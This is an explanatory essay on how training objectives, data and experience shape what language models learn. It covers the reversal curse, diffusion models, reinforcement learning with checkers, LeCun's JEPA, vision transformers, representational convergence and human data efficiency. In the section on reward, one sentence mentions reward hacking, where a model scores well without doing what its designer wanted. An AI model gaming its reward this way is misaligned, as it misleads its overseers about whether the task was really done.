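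## What does the training objective contribute?

Most of the language models compared so far learned by predicting the next token. When engineers change what a model has to predict but keep its architecture nearly the same, some abilities appear or disappear.

### The next-token loss

At each position in a training text, a language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next:

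Loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, the vertical bar means "given", and the sum covers the T tokens that the model must predict. Suppose a model gets the word "Two" and has to predict the rest of "Two plus three is five". With logarithms to base 2, the loss rises by one bit each time the probability halves.

| Next token | Probability from the model | Cost in bits |
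|---|---|---|
| plus | 1/16 | 4 |
| three | 1/8 | 3 |
| is | 1/2 | 1 |
| five | 1/4 | 2 |

The total is 10 bits, so the loss is 2.5 bits per token. Researchers usually use natural logarithms, which give a loss of 1.73 nats per token, and the losses below are also in nats.

If the network now learns to add, "five" becomes nearly certain and the loss drops to about 2 bits. But no further learning can make "three" certain, because nothing earlier in the sentence determines which number comes next. Averaged over all the text from a source, this unavoidable loss is the source's entropy. The average loss equals the entropy plus a penalty for any difference between the model's probabilities and the true ones. To remove the penalty completely, a network has to match the true probabilities, which depend on whatever produced the text. If arithmetic produced some of it, the network has to get the sums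 right.

The argument extends to whole texts, since multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of the full sequence. A perfect next-token predictor would therefore write proofs and stories just as people do, including those that people plan in advance. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) accept that a model could represent these probabilities, but doubt that training always produces one that does.

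The training objective may not produce a general skill, because a model can sometimes lower the loss in simpler ways. For example, a memorised table of one-digit sums predicts the answer to a one-digit sum as well as knowing how to add. The loss is also an average over tokens, so a skill that saves two bits on one token in every 10,000 lowers it by only 0.0002 bits, however important that token is to a reader.

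A model can even predict well with a faulty picture of the world. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for 91 million random drives through Manhattan. On ordinary test drives, the next-token model's top choice was always a legal turn. But when two routes reached the same junction with the same destination, it continued them identically only 65% of the time, although a driver with a map would have no reason to treat them differently. When the researchers repeatedly forced it into random detours, 15% of its routes became invalid.

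### Facts that run one way

Training on a fact stated in one order also doesn't directly train the model to recall it in the other. When a model trains on "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*", the loss formula includes the probability of the description given the name, but not the probability of the name given the description.

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts like this one. When the description came before the name in training, the model could supply the name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When the name came first, the model, given the description, assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Using larger models, paraphrasing the facts and adding other facts in both orders didn't help. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent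 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. Models could reverse a fact if it was in the prompt, so they had no general difficulty with the logic.

One remedy is to change the data. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on text in both directions while keeping names intact. Another is to hide random tokens and train the network to fill them in from the words on both sides. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared this masked objective with next-token prediction in small transformers trained from scratch. On reversed facts, the models trained on next-token prediction scored close to zero, while those trained on the masked objective scored 100%. They then left the first name in each fact visible throughout training, so that the network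 never had to predict it. Accuracy fell to 0% on these facts and on two harder sets tested with larger models. This is very good evidence for the descriptive claim, because it traces an ability to particular terms in the loss.

Training with the masked objective let the network pass the test, but did not give it quite the same kind of knowledge a person has. The network's representations of a fact and its reverse remained far apart, which suggests that it had stored them as two separate entries.

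The objective isn't the only cause either. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave each person and relation its own single symbol instead of a name made of several tokens. Ordinary transformers then learned to reverse new facts, with scores between 0.81 and 0.98, where 1 means the right answer always came first. Wang and Sun argue that with ordinary names, the network fails to connect a person it reads about with the same person when it has to predict them. On this view, reversed data and masking get around the problem without solving it.

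### When the answer gives itself away

Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a puzzle to show how next-token training can fail on a task the network can do. The puzzle uses a graph in which several separate arms extend from a start node. Suppose one arm runs 5, 8, 2, 7 and another runs 5, 3, 9, 4. The network sees a shuffled list of the links, the start (5) and the goal (4), and has to write the path 5, 3, 9, 4. The path is easy to find by working backwards, since only one path leads back from 4.

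During training, however, the network is given the correct path up to the token it has to predict. After 3, it can find 9 by looking for the link that begins with 3, and it can find 4 in the same way. Only the first step, from 5 to 3, requires looking ahead. Once the network has learned to look up the next link, the later tokens provide no further training signal. Getting the first step right requires chaining several lookups, and one wrong lookup makes the result no better than a guess, so partial progress doesn't lower the loss.

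Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a transformer and Mamba, a recurrent architecture, on 200,000 of these graphs. Both fitted the training data, but on new graphs of the same shape they picked an arm at random. When the researchers reversed the answers, so the network had to write 4, 9, 3, 5, even small models trained from scratch solved the puzzle. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) attributes the original failure to optimisation under the next-token objective, since a transformer can express the solution. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) reports that models trained with a masked objective also solve the puzzle reliably.

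This problem is different from the better-known worry about errors building up. A model with a 1% chance of error at each token has an 87% chance of making at least one error in 200 tokens, but it may still recover if it can detect the mistake and go back. In the puzzle, the model never learned the right first step, so it has no good plan to go back to. The puzzle is artificial, though, so it shows that next-token training can fail in this way, but not how often it does so on ordinary text.

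### Hiding words when text is scarce

Masked diffusion models take the fill-in objective further. Training hides a random share of the tokens, from almost none to all of them, and the network predicts the hidden ones. To write, it starts from a blank text and fills it in over several rounds. Autoregressive models, by contrast, write from left to right, one token at a time.

*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared autoregressive and diffusion models with the same transformer design and training settings. Only the prediction target and the direction of attention differed. After a single pass through 100 million tokens of text, the autoregressive model was far ahead, with a loss of 7.07 against 10.65. But its loss stopped improving after about 50 passes, at 3.71, and then got worse as it overfitted. The diffusion model was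 still improving after 500 passes, when its loss was 3.55. Prabhudesai and colleagues attribute this to the random gaps that the diffusion model learns to fill, which turn each sentence into many different prediction tasks. Autoregressive models trained on the tokens in 16 different orders came close to the diffusion result, which supports this explanation.

Later experiments suggest that the objective explains less of the diffusion model's advantage. Both models had used the same weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero and discourages memorising. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) reproduced the advantage at the usual setting, with a loss of 3.60 for the diffusion model and 3.88 for the autoregressive model. With much stronger weight decay, the losses fell to 3.48 and 3.42. The two models are roughly level, because the diffusion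 figure is an upper bound on the true loss.

Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, separated the effect of hiding words from the effect of changing what the model predicts. On six language benchmarks, an ordinary autoregressive model averaged 46.8% and a diffusion model 48.1%. An autoregressive model that still predicted the next token, but from text with random tokens hidden, reached 48.0%. An autoregressive model with dropout, which switches off random units during training, reached 51.3%. Prabhudesai and colleagues had tried hiding tokens from an autoregressive model and found no benefit, so the details of the masking seem to matter. Xu and colleagues estimate that adding a next-token loss on masked text to a well-tuned model is worth about 1.3 times as much data.

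When text is plentiful, diffusion also takes more computation to train than autoregression, by the usual estimate 16 times as much for the same loss. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, got 17.8 times with the older way of scoring. When they scored the same models by the order in which they actually fill in words, the figure fell to 12.8. A different architecture and training in blocks of 32 tokens reduced it to 7.8, and blocks of four reduced it to 3.0. These models write the blocks from left to right, so part of the saving comes from making diffusion more like autoregression.

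### Learning from a checker

All these objectives compare a network's output with text that already exists. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the network writes its own text and a program checks the result. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives these automatic checks as one reason why the method became central to the reasoning models of 2024 to 2026. A typical training step works like this:

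1. The model receives a problem with a checkable answer, such as a sum or a program that has to pass tests.
2. It writes a group of solutions, say eight, choosing tokens at random according to its own probabilities.
3. The checker gives each solution a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.
4. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward. If two of the eight are correct, the average is 0.25, so the correct ones get +0.75 and the others get −0.25.
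5. The learning rule makes the tokens in solutions with positive scores more probable and those in solutions with negative scores less probable.

Training increases the expected reward, E[r(o, a)], where o is the model's output and a is the reference answer. No worked solution is needed. But if all eight attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 tries has less than a 1% chance of getting a correct solution in a group of eight. Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, therefore describes the method as a way of making data, in which computation is used to find good solutions and the model then learns to predict them. The model needs some chance of success beforehand, which is one reason companies pay experts for examples.

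The method may therefore only bring out abilities that the model already had. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tested this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models scored higher than their base models when k was small, but the base models caught up and overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds.

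Suppose, for example, that a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of two problems, and training raises that chance to 90% for the first problem but lowers it to zero for the second. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 5% to 45%. With 100 attempts, the base model has a 99.4% chance of solving each problem, while the trained model can solve only the first.

Pass@k also counts answers that are right by luck. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct, and found that training helped at every value of k by this measure. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts that the standard method makes no progress on problems with no correct attempts, but argues that a curriculum can take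 a model past the base model's limit.

The two sides also disagree about what counts as a new ability. A language model gives every possible answer some probability, however small, so strictly speaking no solution is completely new to it. But suppose a proof takes 100 steps. If the model gets each step right 90% of the time, it will complete the proof about once in 38,000 attempts. If training raises that to 99%, it will succeed 37% of the time. Someone could call this reweighting what the model already knew, but for anyone who needs the proof, the model has gained an ability. The pass@k result is a good reason to expect little from standard training on problems far beyond the base model. It doesn't set a permanent limit, because success on easier problems can make harder ones reachable in the next round of training.

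### Is reward enough?

In 2021, David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton made a much broader claim for reward in a paper called "Reward is enough". One of their examples is a kitchen robot whose reward is cleanliness. To do well, it would have to recognise dirty dishes, handle them, remember where they go and perhaps persuade children to make less mess. The argument has roughly three premises:

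1. In a rich enough environment, getting a lot of even a simple reward takes many different abilities.
2. An agent that maximises the reward will therefore have those abilities, without a separate objective for each.
3. A sufficiently powerful learning method can find such behaviour by trial and error.

It follows that a powerful reinforcement learner in a rich enough environment could become generally intelligent.

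The first two premises are plausible, but they are informative only if the reward is simple. For almost any behaviour, however clever, a designer could write a reward for exactly that behaviour, and then the intelligence would be in the reward. If the reward is simple, the argument depends on the third premise. Suppose a task takes 20 steps with ten options at each, and only the complete correct sequence is rewarded. A learner choosing at random will succeed about once in 10²⁰ attempts. Someone has to make the search easier with intermediate rewards, a well-chosen series of environments or knowledge from earlier training. The same difficulty arose in evolution, since survival and reproduction come too late to teach an animal much, and an essay in Asterisk argues that evolution built many intermediate rewards into the brain.

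This objection is weaker where answers are easy to check and the environment itself provides hard problems. The reward for winning at Go is a single number, but in self-play the opponent improves along with the learner. A proof checker can use a few rules to check proofs of an endless supply of theorems. By contrast, judging a business plan takes much of the skill needed to write one. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) notes that rule-based rewards don't extend to complex tasks, and that hand-designed or learned rewards are open to reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing what the designer wanted. So reward may be enough for mathematics, but that is still far from established for everything else.

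### Predicting something more abstract than tokens

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, wants networks to predict something other than pixels. Suppose a video shows a ball about to roll left or right with equal probability. A network that predicts pixels under a squared loss does best by averaging the two outcomes, which gives two faint balls. It also has to use capacity on unpredictable details, such as the movement of every leaf in the background.

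LeCun's alternative is a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder turns the present, x, into a list of numbers, and the same or a similar encoder does this for the future, y. A predictor then tries to get from one list to the other:

Loss = ‖predictor(encoder(x)) − encoder(y)‖²

Because the target is the encoder's output, the encoder can leave out the leaves and keep the ball. But it could also leave out everything by giving the same output for every input. The loss would then be zero even though the network had learned nothing, so designers have to add something to prevent this. One method is a contrastive loss, which pushes the representations of different things apart.

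LeCun's argument against predicting pixels is weaker when applied to text. A language model has a finite vocabulary, so it can give "left" and "right" a probability of one half each without averaging them, whereas no network could list every possible next video frame. His argument therefore doesn't by itself show that predicting tokens is a mistake.

Some evidence suggests that abstract targets help with language too. Wang and Sun combined a JEPA design with a contrastive loss, and their network learned to reverse facts without reversed text or masking. However, they had to specify where in the network to find each person's representation, and the network did worse when more people shared a first or last name.

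Teoh and colleagues kept the next-token loss and added a second one that trains the transformer to make its next internal state predictable from its current state and the next token. On the Manhattan drives, the share of matching routes that the model continued identically rose from 65% to 71%, and the share of invalid routes after detours fell from 15% to 5%. On a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose from 33% to 55%. The model also solved nearly all of the path puzzles on which ordinary next-token training fails.

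On ordinary text, the benefit was much smaller. With 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, the best version averaged 59.2% on standard benchmarks, against 58.8% for plain next-token training, and was slightly worse at predicting the next token. *LightMTP* (2026) also trained models, of up to 1.5 billion parameters, to predict representations of later tokens. Their internal states carried much more information about later tokens, but they too were somewhat worse at predicting the next one. Perhaps training on ordinary text already gives models most of the ability to look ahead that these benchmarks require, or perhaps the benchmarks require very little of it. Testing much larger models on tasks that require long plans could distinguish between these explanations.

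## What does experience contribute?

Two networks with the same architecture and objective will end up with different abilities if one trains on cookery books and the other on mathematical proofs. They will store different facts, such as how long to boil an egg. They will also learn different regularities in what tends to follow what, different skills, such as converting ounces to grams, and different representations, which are the lists of numbers that a network computes from its inputs and works with internally. Good representations make later learning easier. If a network already represents lemons and limes by similar numbers, most of what it learns about lemons will carry over to limes.

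Experience can also give a network an inductive bias. Suppose a network is trained to predict the second number of a sequence from the first, and all its training sequences are times tables, such as 3, 6, 9 and 7, 14, 21. To predict well, it has to learn to double. It can then predict 22 from 11 alone, although nothing in its architecture favours times tables. The one-weight network that continued 2, 4, 6, 8 had the same bias because of its architecture.

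What a network learns depends on the variety and order of its training data as well as the amount. If every training sequence is a copy of 3, 6, 9, the network can score perfectly by always answering 6, so it learns less from a million copies than from twenty different times tables. If training then switches to sequences in which each number is the square of the one before, the weights will change to suit them and the network may lose its ability to double. If the network could choose its own examples, it could select ones with the numbers it gets wrong instead of depending on them to appear by chance.

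### Can data replace built-in structure?

In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) removed nearly all the assumptions about images that convolution builds in. They cut each photograph into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and gave the patches to a transformer as if they were words in a sentence. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels makes 14 rows of 14 patches. Each patch has a position code, a list of adjustable numbers, but these codes contain no information about the layout at the start of training, so the network has to learn from its data that the 15th patch lies directly below the first.

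When trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million labelled photographs, this vision transformer was a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size. The team then trained both kinds on random samples of a much larger private collection. With 9 million images, a small vision transformer did much worse than a convolutional network that used a similar amount of computation, but with 90 million it did better. After training on all 303 million images, the largest vision transformer correctly classified 88.55% of ImageNet's test photographs. A leading convolutional network trained on the same images scored 87.54% and had used about four times as much computation.

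Training also produced some of the structure that convolution builds in. Neighbouring patches ended up with similar position codes, as did patches in the same row or column, and parts of the early layers attended only to nearby patches. Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that large-scale training "trumps inductive bias".

Convolutional networks caught up three years later. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) trained an existing convolutional architecture, unchanged, on about 4 billion labelled images. It reached 90.4% on ImageNet. They estimate that a vision transformer that scored 90.2% had needed slightly more computation, though only on the type of chip that suited the convolutional network best. They note that many earlier comparisons had used weak convolutional networks. Without the extra images, the best result from the same convolutional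 family was 86.8%, so the added experience made more difference than the choice between convolution and attention.

A network can therefore learn the assumptions of convolution from enough images, and a network that has them built in doesn't seem to perform any worse. But this result does not hold for every assumption. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained networks to predict the forces between atoms. When a molecule rotates, these forces rotate with it. Some of the networks had this symmetry built in, and others had to learn it. The networks with built-in symmetry did better, and their lead grew as the computation increased.

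The difference probably arises because the symmetry of molecules is exact, whereas convolution assumes that position doesn't matter, which is only roughly true of photographs because the sky is usually at the top. The networks without the symmetry kept improving, so the result doesn't refute the simple-recipe claim. But the advantage of building in the symmetry didn't shrink as training went on, as a head start would.

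Designers can also put the symmetry into the data by adding rotated or shifted copies of each example. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (2024) found that such copies can close the gap in data efficiency, although built-in symmetry still helped with large amounts of compute. Making the copies takes the same knowledge as building in the symmetry, since designers have to know that rotating a molecule leaves its physics unchanged. The network then gets this prior knowledge through its experience, which makes the contributions of architecture and experience hard to separate.

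### Structure from data without meaning

Text has both structure and meaning. To find out how much structure alone is worth, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, trained transformers on data that mean nothing at all. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that change step by step according to a local rule. The researchers made their data like this:

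1. A program fills a grid of 12 by 12 cells at random, with ten possible states for each cell.
2. It creates a small network with random weights to serve as the rule. This network never learns. It computes a cell's next state from the current states of the cell and its eight neighbours.
3. The program applies the rule to the whole grid over and over. It keeps the resulting sequence only if standard compression software cannot shrink it to half its size, which excludes very repetitive patterns.
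4. It cuts every grid into squares of four cells and turns each square into one token.

A transformer then learns to predict the next token. Each sequence has its own rule, so memorised patterns help little, and the transformer has to work out the rule from the earlier grids.

Lee and colleagues trained a transformer on 164 million of these automaton tokens, then on ordinary text, mathematics or code. It needed 1.3 to 1.6 times fewer tokens to match a model trained without the automata, and its final perplexity was 4 to 6% lower. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and a perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Training first on the automata even worked better than training first on 1.6 billion tokens of text. Perplexity was 5% lower, and the model learned 1.4 times as fast.

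Most of the benefit was in the attention layers, since resetting those after the automata phase did the most harm. The model also had far more attention units that search for an earlier occurrence of the current pattern, which helps with copying and continuing patterns in text. Later training on code benefited most from automata with fairly simple patterns, and training on web text from automata with more complex ones.

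In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) reproduced the gain and then found a simpler way to get it. In their model with 400 million parameters, the automata lowered perplexity by 5.4%. When they made the random starting values of the weights that represent each token 50 times smaller, perplexity fell by 9.0% without automata, and adding automata made no further difference. In this experiment, a poor choice of starting weights had made the automata look more useful than they were.

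With only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, on the scale of what a child hears, training on automata still helped even with the best starting weights, but by a billion tokens it no longer did. Training on automata also takes computation that could be used for text. When all models had the same amount of computation, those that reread the same 100 million tokens predicted new text better than those that used part of their computation on automata.

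The comparison with 1.6 billion tokens of text may also have put the text at a disadvantage. Lee and colleagues restarted the training procedure between the two phases, and Stern and colleagues found that such a restart worsens a model trained only on text.

Stern and colleagues also tested the effect of order. In one set of runs, a model spent the first 5% of its computation on automata, and in another, automata made up 5% of every batch of training data. The first model began to lose its skill at predicting automata as soon as the text started, while the second kept improving. The same thing happened with computer code. But mixing in the automata made little difference to how well the model predicted text, so forgetting doesn't fully explain why the automata helped so little.

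These experiments support part of Lee and colleagues' idea. A network can get something useful from meaningless data, probably practice at working out a rule from context. But ordinary text provides the same practice, and a billion tokens of it seem to be enough. Lee and colleagues' largest models had 3 billion parameters, more than three times as many as Stern and colleagues' largest, so a benefit might still exist at larger scales, but Stern and colleagues found no sign that the benefit grows with computation.

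### Do different networks learn the same representations?

Photographs and text record the same world. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that networks trained on either will converge on a shared representation as they grow, whatever their architecture and objective. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of objects. In this analogy, the training data are the shadows, and larger networks come closer to representing the objects that cast them. If the hypothesis is right, the designer's choices affect how fast a network learns much more than they affect the representation it ends up with.

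Huh and colleagues compared networks by which items each one represents similarly, because the tenth number in one network has nothing to do with the tenth in another. They took 1,024 pictures with captions from Wikipedia. For each picture, they listed the ten other pictures that a vision network represented most similarly, and for its caption, the ten other captions that a language model represented most similarly. The score is the share of items that the two lists have in common, averaged over all the pictures. An average of three matches out of ten gives a score of 0.3, and chance alone gives about 0.01.

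Language models that predicted text better also had representations more similar to those of vision networks. But the similarity score reached only 0.16, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between that and a perfect match is noise or a real difference.

They give several reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend towards simple solutions. They also have a proof for an idealised world. Suppose a network learns to judge whether two observations, a and b, occurred close together in time. Its best representation f then satisfies:

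f(a) · f(b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ] + constant

The left side measures how similar the two representations are. P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together, and P(a) and P(b) are their separate probabilities. If thunder and lightning each occur in 1% of moments and both occur in 0.5%, they coincide 50 times as often as they would by chance, so the network represents them as similar. If every event produces exactly one picture and one phrase, the ratios are the same for pictures and phrases, so both networks learn the same similarities.

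Real data don't meet this condition, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge. A caption leaves out most of what a photograph shows, and no photograph can fully convey a belief in freedom of speech. This may be why language models only partly match vision networks. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) extends the proof to LeCun's type of architecture, again on the condition that the different kinds of data show the same world and that the training pairs relate the same states of it.

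The way researchers measured similarity had exaggerated the convergence. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger networks score higher on many measures even when their representations are unrelated. Their representations are longer lists of numbers, which leave more room for chance agreement. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs to choose from. Gröger and colleagues estimated the level of chance agreement by shuffling which caption went with which picture. After they corrected for it, the trend largely disappeared for measures of the overall arrangement. It survived for measures of shared neighbours, so the networks agreed on which items were close together but not on how close they were.

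Even the agreement between vision and language models on neighbours is coarse. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) increased the pool from 1,024 pictures to 15 million, and the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small pool, the nearest match for a photograph of a car may be the only other car. In a large one, the vision network's nearest match may be a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same model of car. Two vision networks, or two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger pools, so pool size alone doesn't explain the fall. When they counted the nearest 1% of the pool as neighbours, agreement between vision and language stayed stable. They also found that recent language models no longer followed the original trend on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

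That last finding depends on the captions. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 language models with detailed, human-written captions. The correlation between a model's MMLU score and its agreement with a vision network was 0.66, compared with 0.46 for the noisier Wikipedia captions. Shortening the detailed captions to a tenth of their length lowered the correlation only to 0.59. However, agreement did not correlate significantly with skill at school mathematics.

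With good captions, the scores rose above 0.3. This was higher than for CLIP and SigLIP 2, two systems trained to match pictures with text, but still well below the scores of about 0.5 for networks trained on the same kind of data. Herbst and colleagues used 1,024 pictures and ten neighbours, so their results don't address Koepke and colleagues' point about fine detail. The 2025 study *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* goes further, reporting that vision and language models share subtle distinctions that match human judgments.

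Calling any of this a representation of reality also faces a philosophical objection. Suppose a network responds the same way to horses and to cows on dark nights. Its response might represent horses, with occasional mistakes, or it might represent "horse or cow on a dark night" and be right every time. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures based on correlation cannot solve it, and suggests looking at how a system uses its representations in tasks.

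The broad agreement is still good evidence that experience shapes representations, because networks with different architectures and objectives arrive at similar categories. But the networks' training data reflect human choices as well as a shared world, since people chose what to photograph and what to write about, and many of those photographs and texts ended up on the same internet. The evidence doesn't support the stronger conclusion that text alone would eventually teach a network everything that images could.

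### Learning from one's own actions

Photographs and text are also alike in that the network had no part in choosing them. A learner that chooses its own data can need far less of it. Suppose a dial has 1,024 settings and a machine jams at every setting above some unknown point. Someone who tries the middle setting, then the middle of the remaining half, and so on, will find the point in ten tries. Someone who watches other people try random settings has to wait until they have tried both the highest setting that works and the lowest that jams, which takes about 1,500 tries on average.

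An agent that acts also learns what happens after its own mistakes. The transformer trained on legal drives through Manhattan often went wrong after forced detours, which its training data did little to prepare it for.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton argue that experience will become the main source of progress. They use "experience" in a narrower sense than usual, to mean the data an agent gathers by interacting with an environment itself. They accept that imitating people has given language models remarkably general abilities, but according to TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025), they think progress from human data alone is slowing. Text records what people have already found out, so to go beyond it an agent has to try things and see what happens. Silver and Sutton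 expect agents that learn mostly in this way to reach superhuman abilities.

Human text limits a model less strictly than this suggests. A model trained on every chemistry paper may connect two results that no single chemist knew together, and so make a discovery without an experiment. But it will often need a test to find out whether the connection is real. Reinforcement learning with a checker already provides such tests in mathematics and programming, though it depends on earlier imitation, because a language model's first successes come largely from training on human text.

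Gwern doubts that choosing or acting explains much about human intelligence. A learner that explores well could in principle need exponentially less data, but children watch the same video hundreds of times and explore a new game largely at random. An adult who planned the exploration would learn much faster. Gwern is just as sceptical about embodiment, the idea that AI lacks common sense because it has no body. If bodies provided an essential kind of data, training on robot data should improve a model's other abilities. Gwern reports "zero transfer" from such data, citing DeepMind's Gato, a single network trained on text, games and the control of a robot arm. Language models have, however, helped robots.

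This is a reasonable challenge to embodiment, but Gato dates from 2022 and one system cannot settle the question. The shortage of robot data may also be part of the explanation. Huh and colleagues note that robots are expensive and slow, which limits the quantity and diversity of their data. A network trained on much of the internet may have little to gain from thousands of recordings of an arm stacking blocks, but we can infer little from this about what it would learn from more varied experience.

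An agent can also act without a body. It can run a program, query a database or try a proof, and often get an answer within seconds. Gwern's evidence about robots therefore bears only indirectly on Silver and Sutton's argument. The harder problem for their argument is that many useful experiments are slow, whether or not the agent has a body. A Go program can play millions of games against itself in days, but an agent testing whether a new crop survives the winter has to wait until spring.

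## Why do people learn from so much less data than machines?

When experiments are slow, a learner has to get a lot from each result, and people are much better than machines at learning from little data. Patel estimated in June 2026 that someone who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in roughly 200 million by adulthood, while frontier models (the most capable at any time) train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. If a word counts as one token, 10 trillion tokens is 50,000 times as much language as an adult has taken in, and 100 trillion is 500,000 times as much.

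Practical skills show a similar gap. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data, even if we count everything the teenager learned about the physical world in the previous 16 years. Most people can learn to operate a robot arm by remote control within hours, but millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not been enough for robots to do complex, open-ended work by themselves.

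### What counts as a person's data?

Words are a small part of what reaches a child's brain. Patel estimates that all the senses supply the equivalent of tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, which brings the ratio of machine to human data down to the hundreds or thousands.

A child may receive more data than a model when the data is counted in bits. Measurements on guinea pigs suggest that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. A child is awake for roughly 200 million seconds before the age of 12, so the brain receives about 2,400 trillion bits in that time, including a small allowance for what the second eye adds. A training set of 40 trillion tokens, at about four bits each, holds 160 trillion bits. By this count, the child has had 15 times as much data as the model.

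Gwern objects that the raw number of bits matters little, because most of what we see is repetitive and easy to predict. A child who looks at a wall for an hour receives 36 billion bits from each eye and learns almost nothing.

Blind people provide better evidence. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like learning, thinks vision supplies more than 99% of our sensory data. Yet people who are born blind, or who are both deaf and blind, are about as capable as anyone else except where the missing sense matters directly. Byrnes suggests putting them on the same charts as sighted people and language models, and adding the images that the models trained on. Patel also points to deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading, who he thinks take in far fewer than 200 million words.

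If losing 99% of the data makes so little difference, the quantity of visual data cannot explain why people learn so efficiently. The senses may still contribute, though. A blind child still picks things up, drops them, bumps into furniture and asks questions, and a little of this may teach what a sighted child learns from a lot of looking. Patel's point about deaf people is weaker, because he gives no measurements and a child with signing parents may see about as much language as a hearing child hears.

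The other disputed item is evolution, which gave people a head start that a network with random weights doesn't have. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold anything like the contents of a trained model, so evolution probably supplied good settings and loss functions instead. He also argues that if training on trillions of tokens only made up for the evolution a model missed, the trained model should then learn new skills with as little teaching as an educated adult needs. But an adult can learn a new programming language without a hundred teachers, while AI companies pay hundreds of experts to produce examples for each new skill.

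### Would a bigger network close the gap?

Larger networks learn more from each example, and the brain is larger than any of today's models. It has about 100 trillion synapses (the connections between nerve cells), while Patel estimates that frontier models have roughly 5 trillion parameters. Perhaps a network as large as the brain would learn as efficiently.

A scaling law gives a way to check. The best-known one comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), in which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models to find the best balance between size and data. People call it the Chinchilla law, after a model the team then built:

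Loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

This is the formula used above to compare transformers with hybrids, for N parameters and D training tokens. A/N^α, the parameter term, is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and B/D^β, the data term, is the extra loss from having too little data. More parameters can shrink only the parameter term, so there is a limit to how much data they can replace. We can work out this limit in four steps:

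1. The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D. With a fixed budget, 1% more parameters therefore means about 1% fewer tokens.
2. This trade shrinks the parameter term by α% of its size and increases the data term by β% of its size. At the best balance the two changes cancel, so α × (parameter term) = β × (data term). If we set the data term to 1, the parameter term is β/α.
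3. With unlimited parameters, the parameter term disappears. The data term can then grow from 1 to 1 + β/α without making the total loss any worse.
4. The data term is proportional to 1/D^β, so the number of tokens can fall by a factor of (1 + β/α)^(1/β).

With the original constants, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849, the factor is about 8.5. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 240 training runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart and fitted the law again. They found that the earlier constants were wrong because the original software had stopped before reaching the best fit. Their constants, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, give a factor of about 7.1.

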